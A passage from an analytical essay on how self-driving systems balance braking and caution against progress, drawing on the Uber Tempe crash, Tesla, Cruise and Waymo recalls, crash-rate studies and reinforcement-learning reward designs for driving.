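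| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
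| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could use a pedestrian's measured movement to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

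At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that to work, and the software registered an emergency.

### A one-second delay and two braking limits

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, a rate of change called jerk that passengers feel as a jolt. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

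If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed by a few miles per hour, mainly for a planned right turn.

The effect of the delay follows from the stopping-distance formula, where v is speed, t is the delay and a is the braking rate:

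stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, braking immediately at 7 m/s² stops the car in 26.6 m. A one-second delay adds 19.3 m, for a total of 45.9 m. The recorded speeds imply that Herzberg was about 22.3 m away when the emergency began. Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time at that rate, but it could have hit her much more slowly. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives the following estimates.

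| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her position |
|---|---|
| Recorded response | 39 mph |
| One-second delay, then 9 m/s² | 36 mph |
| No delay, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| No delay, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| No delay, 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| No delay, 9 m/s² at once | Stops just short |

The estimates ignore the time that brakes take to respond. The estimate with a one-second delay includes the slowing recorded during that second, while those without a delay start from 43.2 mph and include only the emergency braking. By these estimates, removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Removing the jerk limit but keeping the delay would have achieved even less.

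### False alarms and late braking

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detected a nonexistent hazard and the car might respond with an extreme manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre is dangerous as well as unpleasant, because a driver following closely may not be able to stop. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking.

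Waiting a second filters out false alarms that disappear on their own, but it delays the response to every real hazard by the same second. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the harm that braking now would prevent compared with waiting, and F the harm that a needless hard stop would cause. Braking at once is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × F

Suppose prompt braking in a real emergency prevents 200 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. The car should then brake at once if its software produces at most 200 false alarms for every real one. If it produces 300, waiting does less harm on average, but only because the software is so bad at recognising hazards. If better perception cut the number to 50, braking at once would do less harm.

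A car could also brake moderately while it checks the hazard, or warn its operator at the start of the one-second delay. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that Uber's delay reduced safety, particularly when combined with the rule against braking to soften an unavoidable collision.

False alarms do not fully explain the second rule, because it applied after the one-second check. Under this rule, a car that could just avoid a pedestrian would brake as hard as its limits allowed, while a car slightly closer would slow only gradually. A planner would behave this way if its cost function had a fixed penalty for any collision and a small penalty for harsh braking. Once a collision was certain, braking hard would add to the second penalty without reducing the first. With the speed-dependent collision penalty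 described earlier, v² + 0.5, the penalty for hitting someone at 17 mph would be about a fifth of that at 39 mph, so braking would be worthwhile. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber's software calculated such penalties, but a hand-written rule can contain the same mistake as a badly designed reward.

### The safety driver and the other causes

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

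The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of this distraction. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about 2 seconds before the impact. That estimate is probably cautious, because it seems to assume the car had to stop by the time of the actual crash, but a braking car would have taken longer to reach Herzberg.

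The NTSB also held that her distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The contributing causes the NTSB listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and supervisors rarely checked video from the cameras facing the operators. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

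Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said the Uber and Volvo radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

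Two factors outside Uber also contributed to the crash. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. Arizona's transport department had provided too little oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a safety department and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

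The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay in stages, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Better perception and prediction must account for most of that gain, because the old delay had added only one second.

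Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it had tested the new software only at speeds up to 25 mph, where a car travels 11 m during a second of waiting instead of 19 m, so the result doesn't show how often it would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

### Press reports of internal targets

According to MyJoyOnline, documents leaked in 2017 show that Uber measured its progress by the miles between human takeovers of any kind, between "critical" takeovers to avoid harm, and between "bad experiences", a measure of how smooth the ride was. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* gives harsh braking as an example of a bad experience. Morris (2017) reported in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that drivers took over every 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017.

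By March 2018, Uber's goal was 13 miles between interventions, slightly more than one lap of the Tempe route. Its cars "struggled" to reach it, according to company documents obtained by The New York Times and summarised by Gonzalez in *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says*. The Arizona team wanted to give the chief executive a ride without any intervention during a planned visit, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, wrote that Uber had reduced some safety precautions. That December, Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, described a leaked email warning top management of frequent accidents before the crash.

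The NTSB did not list any of these targets among the causes. A company that counts harsh braking as a bad experience has a reason to suppress false alarms, but it is only an inference that this measure influenced the one-second delay.

### Miles per disengagement and California's rules

Miles per disengagement, the average distance driven between the times the automated system stops driving, was the usual public measure of progress. The Lowdown Blog (2018), reposting an Ars Technica article, compared Uber's 13 miles in Arizona with 5,600 for Waymo and 1,250 for Cruise in California. But the companies counted disengagements differently. Uber's figure covered takeovers for any reason, while Google's reports on the cars that became Waymo's left out many thousands of routine disengagements a year, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human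 Help*.

Even with a common definition, the figure would depend on how difficult the roads were and how cautious the operator was. It also gives the same weight to a precautionary takeover as to one that prevents a death. As the NTSB noted, a developer can improve the figure by making the system keep driving where it would previously have handed over control. An inattentive operator also improves it. When the Tempe car hit Herzberg, it had driven for 19 minutes without a disengagement, and for much of that time nobody was watching the road.

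California used to require an annual report of disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in new rules dated 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV argued that the reports had given no meaningful insight into safety and had included precautionary and routine takeovers. However, the old definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only technical failures and cases where safety required a takeover.

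Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet. The exact requirements depend on the permit type and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, as Inside Global Tech explains. For a car with a test driver, a system failure is a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the software from driving reliably and leads the driver to take over. This count can therefore omit failures that the driver doesn't notice.

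The hard-braking reports contain more detail than a count of disengagements. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) includes the type of object, its distance, how fast the gap was closing and the highest braking rate. The distance and closing speed give the time-to-collision, which helps show whether the braking was necessary. But a company can reduce its number of hard-braking events by suppressing the braking, as Uber did. The Tempe crash would have appeared in collision reports, but if the same software had held back the brakes and a pedestrian had stepped clear in time, the company would have had no hard braking to report.

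## Stopping too little and too long on public roads

Uber's one-second delay became public because a death led to a federal investigation. For less serious faults, the best record is usually a recall filing. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and explain the remedy, which for software is normally an update sent to the cars. The manufacturer writes the description of the defect, so it may be selective, but it sometimes shows which of two aims took priority. Cars that stop for too long are harder to study this way, because blocking a street rarely leads to a recall.

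### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of owners an early version of its driver-assistance software, then called FSD Beta. It included a feature that let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop". The feature had to be enabled in the settings, and the car had to be travelling at less than 5.6 mph towards a junction where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also needed sufficient visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

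Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature on all 53,822 cars that had the software. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that there had been "no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The limit in the filing was 5.6 mph, and a car at that speed has about eight times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph.

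The feature saved very little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², rolling through at 5.6 mph is about 1.7 seconds quicker than stopping and setting off again at once. The filing doesn't include Tesla's reason for adding it. Tesla may have wanted a smoother ride, or cars that behave as other drivers expect, since many people roll through empty junctions.

The car made rolling stops by design, not because of poor perception or a missing rule. Engineers had written a rule that permitted the illegal manoeuvre where they considered the risk low. They had put some other benefit ahead of strictly obeying the law, even if no reward function contained a number for it.

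Removing the rule did not end incomplete stops. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 under pressure from NHTSA, which said the software might fail to stop completely, drive straight on from a turn-only lane or break speed limits. Tesla now says its software imitates good human driving. A policy trained that way would probably learn rolling stops from its examples unless engineers removed those examples or penalised rolling stops.

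### Speed profiles and the red-light inquiry

According to MotorBiscuit, a car site, the rolling stop worked only when the owner had chosen a driving profile called "Assertive". Tesla has since added more profiles, and by October 2025 they ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others.

A profile lets the person in the car decide how much to favour speed over caution, although pedestrians and other drivers share the risk and have no say. The menu shows that Tesla can adjust this balance, but not how. A profile might change the weights in a cost function, raise a target speed, or make a neural network imitate faster drivers.

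NHTSA opened an inquiry that month into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency started with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports were of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and four of those injured someone.

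At least some of the cars that ran red lights had apparently first come to a complete stop. The software might penalise waiting too heavily, or it might have misread the light, responded to a signal for another lane, or copied the movement of cars alongside. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Too heavy a penalty for waiting would probably cause incidents at many junctions, so a cluster at one points more towards a perception or map error there.

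By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including how the software classified the signals, whether it was right, and what the car planned to do. The fault lies in planning if the software classified a light as red and still planned to cross, and in perception if it classified the light as green. Tesla's answers were due by 19 January 2026. Neither NHTSA document identifies a cause.

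The agency also asked how many miles people drive with FSD engaged. Without that figure, nobody can calculate complaints per mile. Many violations also probably go unreported. NHTSA is particularly interested in whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, because they must supervise FSD and remain responsible for obeying the law.

NHTSA is now conducting a smaller review of Tesla's robotaxis, which have no such driver. A September 2026 petition alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on three videos, with no reported crashes. NHTSA opened the review to decide whether to grant the petition, so the review is not a finding that the allegation is true.

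### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with injuries.

The second movement was a designed response to a collision. After a crash, the software's Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), this depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reported that an analysis by Exponent, an engineering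 consultancy, found that the software had also failed to detect where the woman was and had made an error about the car's own position.

Pulling over is often sensible. After a minor scrape on a busy road, a stationary car may cause a second crash or block an ambulance. Moving it becomes dangerous if someone is underneath or trapped against it. Let q be the probability that someone is in that position, D the harm done by dragging them, and S the harm avoided by clearing the lane. Pulling over is better only when

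q × D < (1 − q) × S

If dragging someone does 500 times as much harm as clearing the lane prevents, the car should stay put whenever q is above about 0.2%. Software that acts only on the most likely description of a collision can make a serious mistake here. If it assigns a 95% probability to a sideways scrape and 5% to a trapped pedestrian, it will pull over, even though 5% is 25 times the threshold. It should choose the action with the lowest expected harm, which in this case is to wait until a person has checked.

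A perception error best explains the Cruise case, since the software chose its response based on a false description of the collision. The car also had no rule requiring it to stay still when it could not rule out that someone was underneath, which made the error worse. Nothing Cruise has published shows that the software correctly identified the woman but prioritized clearing the lane.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the new version, but didn't explain in the filing whether engineers had improved the detection, changed the rule or done both. Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out that Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted. The law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct examined the company's dealings with regulators but not the safety of its cars, according to Luu's notes on the firm's report. California's DMV had suspended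 Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the next morning.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare to find by ordinary test driving. But according to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025. A fleet driving that much with Cruise's fault could have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks on average.

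Cruise's cars had also braked too readily. NHTSA accepted, in a separate inquiry into unexpected hard braking, that software updates to perception, prediction and planning had made such incidents less common. Adjusting a single weight for caution could not have fixed both faults, because one update had to make the cars stop less often and the other had to keep them stopped.

### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

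In 2025, journalists and San Francisco residents reported that Waymo's robotaxis had begun to drive more assertively, changing lanes more readily and hesitating less at junctions. Waymo's managers told the press that the cars needed to be somewhat assertive to keep up with traffic.

Waymo has not published any increase in the reward for progress, and better predictions could have the same effect. Suppose a planner accepts a gap only if the chance of conflict is below 1%. If an update cuts its estimate for a typical gap from 2% to 0.5%, the car will start taking gaps it used to reject, even though the 1% limit has not changed.

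A recall that December shows how much a change in prediction can matter. Drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the bus was still signalling. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and gives an unusually clear account of the cause.

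Waymo's software had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car, which led cars to pass school buses illegally.

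The evidence for a fault in priorities is much stronger here than in the Tesla red-light reports. Waymo says the remedy ensures that the software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stationary for a bus with its signals on. The wrong priority was harmless until the new prediction method triggered it, so correcting either the priority or the prediction method might have prevented the violations. Correcting the priority is safer because another mistaken prediction would not then send the car past the bus.

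The filing lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor measure of the problem because few miles include a stopped school bus. It would be better to divide the violations by the number of buses for which a car had to stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing omits those figures.

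Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. The following November, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

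The later violations may have other causes. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 alongside similar ones and has not yet determined the probable cause. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus that month and moved off after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Reordering the car's priorities would not prevent that kind of error.

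### Cars that stood still in a power cut

In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and stayed where they were. They blocked streets, held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and forced Waymo to suspend its service. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars normally treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

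Checks that are harmless when one traffic signal fails can block a city when hundreds fail together, because the workers who answer the cars' requests can quickly fall behind. Ten workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, so they can roughly keep up with 18 requests a minute. If the number rises to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one faces a delay of about 15 minutes.

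The best explanation is that the cars had no rule for what to do when no answer came. They knew how to cross a dark junction and usually did. Asking for confirmation reduced each car's own risk but mostly delayed everyone behind it. A stronger penalty for waiting would have been a dangerous way to get the cars moving, like the penalties that made crashing worthwhile behind a blocked lane. A car could instead pull into a safe space after a set time, or treat the junction as an all-way stop and cross if its view is clear. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

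### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals in 2026

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026 over cars that kept moving when they should have stopped or stayed out.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop |
| July | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and continued along them |
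| November | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic |

In the flood incident on 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep but drove on at reduced speed, so perception was not the cause. The road had a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the fault to "higher speed roadways", where stopping suddenly could cause a rear-end collision. The software may therefore have weighed that risk against the risk from the water, or it may have had no rule that required a stop. Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, which avoided the choice between stopping and driving on.

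In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars drove into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs that Waymo says they had not recognised. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. The cars' priorities may have mattered there, because a car trying to avoid another hazard might treat the gap between two cones as free space.

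The remedy addressed both explanations by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which allows a response to the risk before the car is sure of it. Cruise's software lacked this kind of caution after its collision.

Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. They did so eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a post on a car news site. One car tried to get round a police rolling roadblock, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from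 the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car had stopped for an officer, but passing traffic then blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies. A human driver would assume that the instruction to stop still applied, but the car seems to have lacked a rule that kept the instruction in force. Uber's software had similarly discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A higher weight on obeying police would not have helped if Waymo's software no longer registered the order.

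Speed can also be a problem when a car breaks no obvious rule. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and a crossing guard and other children were nearby, according to NHTSA. Head Topics reports that the car was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone.

With a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 7.9 m to stop from 17 mph and 3.7 m from 10 mph. No sensor can detect a child hidden behind a vehicle, so the car's speed has to allow for that possibility before anyone appears. Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on how likely a child was to run out and how much delay would be acceptable on every trip past the school. It isn't clear from the accounts of the crash how Waymo's software weighted that risk against the delay.

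### Crash rates and what they leave out

Waymo says in its defence that its cars crash far less often than people do. After the school-bus incidents, its chief safety officer said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This matches the 92% reduction in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, which also repeats company figures of 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with a serious one.

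The main peer-reviewed evidence also comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues at the company published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in 2025. They compared crash rates on driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, based on crash records. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

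A difference this large is probably real, even though the estimates for human drivers include some guesses about unreported minor crashes. The serious-injury result is less certain than the others because it is based on very few Waymo crashes. The comparison group also includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers and people in older cars. That is the right group for estimating the effect of replacing average traffic with robotaxis, but the comparison doesn't show that robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person in a modern car.

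The study covers ordinary streets, so it provides little evidence about the freeway driving that Waymo halted in 2026. Deaths are even harder to compare. Roughly 1.2 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven, so even the 200 million miles that Waymo has now reported would be expected to include only two or three deaths at that rate.

Tesla's published figures, given earlier, measure the car and driver together, because a driver supervises FSD and can prevent some of its crashes. Robotaxis have no such driver, so comparing the two companies' miles per crash would not show which software drives better.

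A crash rate can also stay low while a serious fault goes unnoticed. At Cruise's estimated frequency, its fault would have caused roughly one to six collisions in 56.7 million miles, and possibly none. Waymo's injury-crash rate does not include the 12 school-bus citations, because they involved no collision, or the cars stranded by the power cut, although one of those cars may have delayed an ambulance or a fire engine for 40 minutes.

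## Reward designs meant to reduce the conflict

Companies usually correct faults like Waymo's one at a time, by adding a rule or reordering two priorities. Researchers have also tried changing the form of the objective so that fewer terms conflict or people can set the trade-off more openly. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

### Rewarding only route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, cut the reward down to one source of points. At each step, the car earns

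r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each p is a factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and falls below 1 when it doesn't. A collision or other major infraction ends the drive, and T also subtracts 1 point for a collision or running a red light. A faultless drive earns 100 points, however long it takes.

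The researchers compared this reward with the one used to train Roach, an older CARLA policy. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a target speed, position and direction, all computed by hand-written rules. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there gets the full speed reward. Some of the cars trained on this reward learned to stop at green lights and wait for them to turn red. Most later unlearned this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

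The same algorithm trained policies on both rewards, using two batch sizes. The batch size is the number of recorded steps that the program averages over for each update. The table gives the mean driving score of five trained policies.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on the Roach reward stayed still on many routes, because a stationary car still collects points for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that smaller batches make the updates noisy enough for a policy to escape such behavior. The route-completion reward gives a stationary car no points, and cars trained on it performed better with the larger batch.

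Comparing each reward at its better batch size, the new one leads by only 4 points. That is little more than the uncertainty from five training runs. Its main advantage is that it tolerates large batches, which let engineers run many simulators in parallel. With 30 times as much driving and a batch of 16,384, the score rose from 31 to 64. These are the results on Longest6 v2, the set of 36 CARLA routes:

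| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Route-completion reward | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Summed reward | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Summed reward | 7 | 39% |

The 42-point lead over Roach overstates the effect of the reward, because CaRL also had far more training data, better training settings and a wider view of the road. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 90.6 when the traffic could react. The rule-based PDM planner scored slightly higher, at 92.8 and 92.1.

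The new reward removes the incentive to crash into a broken-down van. Waiting carries no penalty, while driving the last 5 m into the van on a 1.5 km route earns a third of a point but incurs a one-point crash penalty. The reward still fails the audit's crash comparison, because a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty, T, small so that a policy that still drives badly can score more by setting off than by staying parked.

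Their reward has no term for speed, because discounting already makes early progress worth more than late progress. As a result, the discount factor also affects how much risk the car will take. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and travels at 5 m/s on that 1.5 km route. Each step earns 0.033 points, and with the published discount factor of 0.99, the rest of the drive is worth about 3.3 points now. Waiting five seconds at a junction cuts this to 2.0. If going immediately brings a probability q of crashing, the two choices are equal when

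3.3 × (1 − q) − q = 2.0

This gives a q of about 30%, or about 5% with a discount factor of 0.999. The factors for unsafe driving, including one for a short time-to-collision, would lower both figures. Even so, the discount factor, which engineers usually choose to make training work, can change the acceptable risk sixfold.

### Why a product behaves differently from a sum

Suppose a reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1, for progress, lane position and comfort.

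| Behaviour | Progress | Lane position | Comfort | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Creeping | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Driving roughly | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Driving well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |

When the reward terms are added, a parked car earns two-thirds as much as a car driving well. A beginner's rough driving earns only 0.3 more than staying parked, so a modest risk of crashing would make parking the better choice. When the terms are multiplied, good lane position and comfort earn nothing unless the car makes progress.

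The drawback of multiplying the factors is that a car loses less reward for bad driving when it is moving slowly. Halving the comfort factor lowers the reward by 0.5 at full progress, by 0.05 when the car is creeping and by nothing at a standstill, so the product adds no penalty for stopping in the middle of a junction. Jaeger and colleagues can keep a factor low for several steps after an infraction, so that the car loses reward once it moves again.

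Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, used offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from a fixed set of recordings without a simulator. Their reward multiplies progress at each step by six factors, for staying on the road, lane position, direction, speed, time-to-collision and comfort. No factor can fall below 0.1, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress but never cancels it. The formula then subtracts penalties for nearly leaving the road and for a very short time-to-collision, which apply even when the car is stationary.

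If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, its return for the whole 3.2-second segment becomes −5. It therefore loses any reward for progress earlier in that segment, which it would keep under CaRL's formula.

On the same nuPlan test as CaRL, the resulting planner scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 84.3 with reacting traffic. The reward seems to contribute little to these scores. A version trained only by imitation scored 89.8 and 82.4, and adding the reward changed these to 89.4 and 83.4. The rest of the gain came with a penalty for manoeuvres that didn't fit the recorded movement of surrounding traffic. Scores varied by one or two points between checkpoints of the same training run. Selim and colleagues did not test a summed reward for comparison.

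Their planner also did badly at going around obstacles. It scored 62.7 overall on the difficult interPlan scenes, the best of the five planners compared. But on the scenes where the car has to edge past something, it scored 51.8, while the best rival scored 73.0. The lane-position factor may be partly responsible, since it reduces the reward for pulling out.

### One policy trained under many weightings

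Designers can train a policy on many sets of reward weights instead of looking for one good set. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a fast simulator called Gigaflow. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars. Each car's reward depends on its own randomly drawn weights, and the policy receives those weights as input along with the traffic around the car. The policy learns to drive under each weighting, so an engineer can later enter the weights for the driving style they want.

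Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. These are some of their reward terms:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | Fixed |
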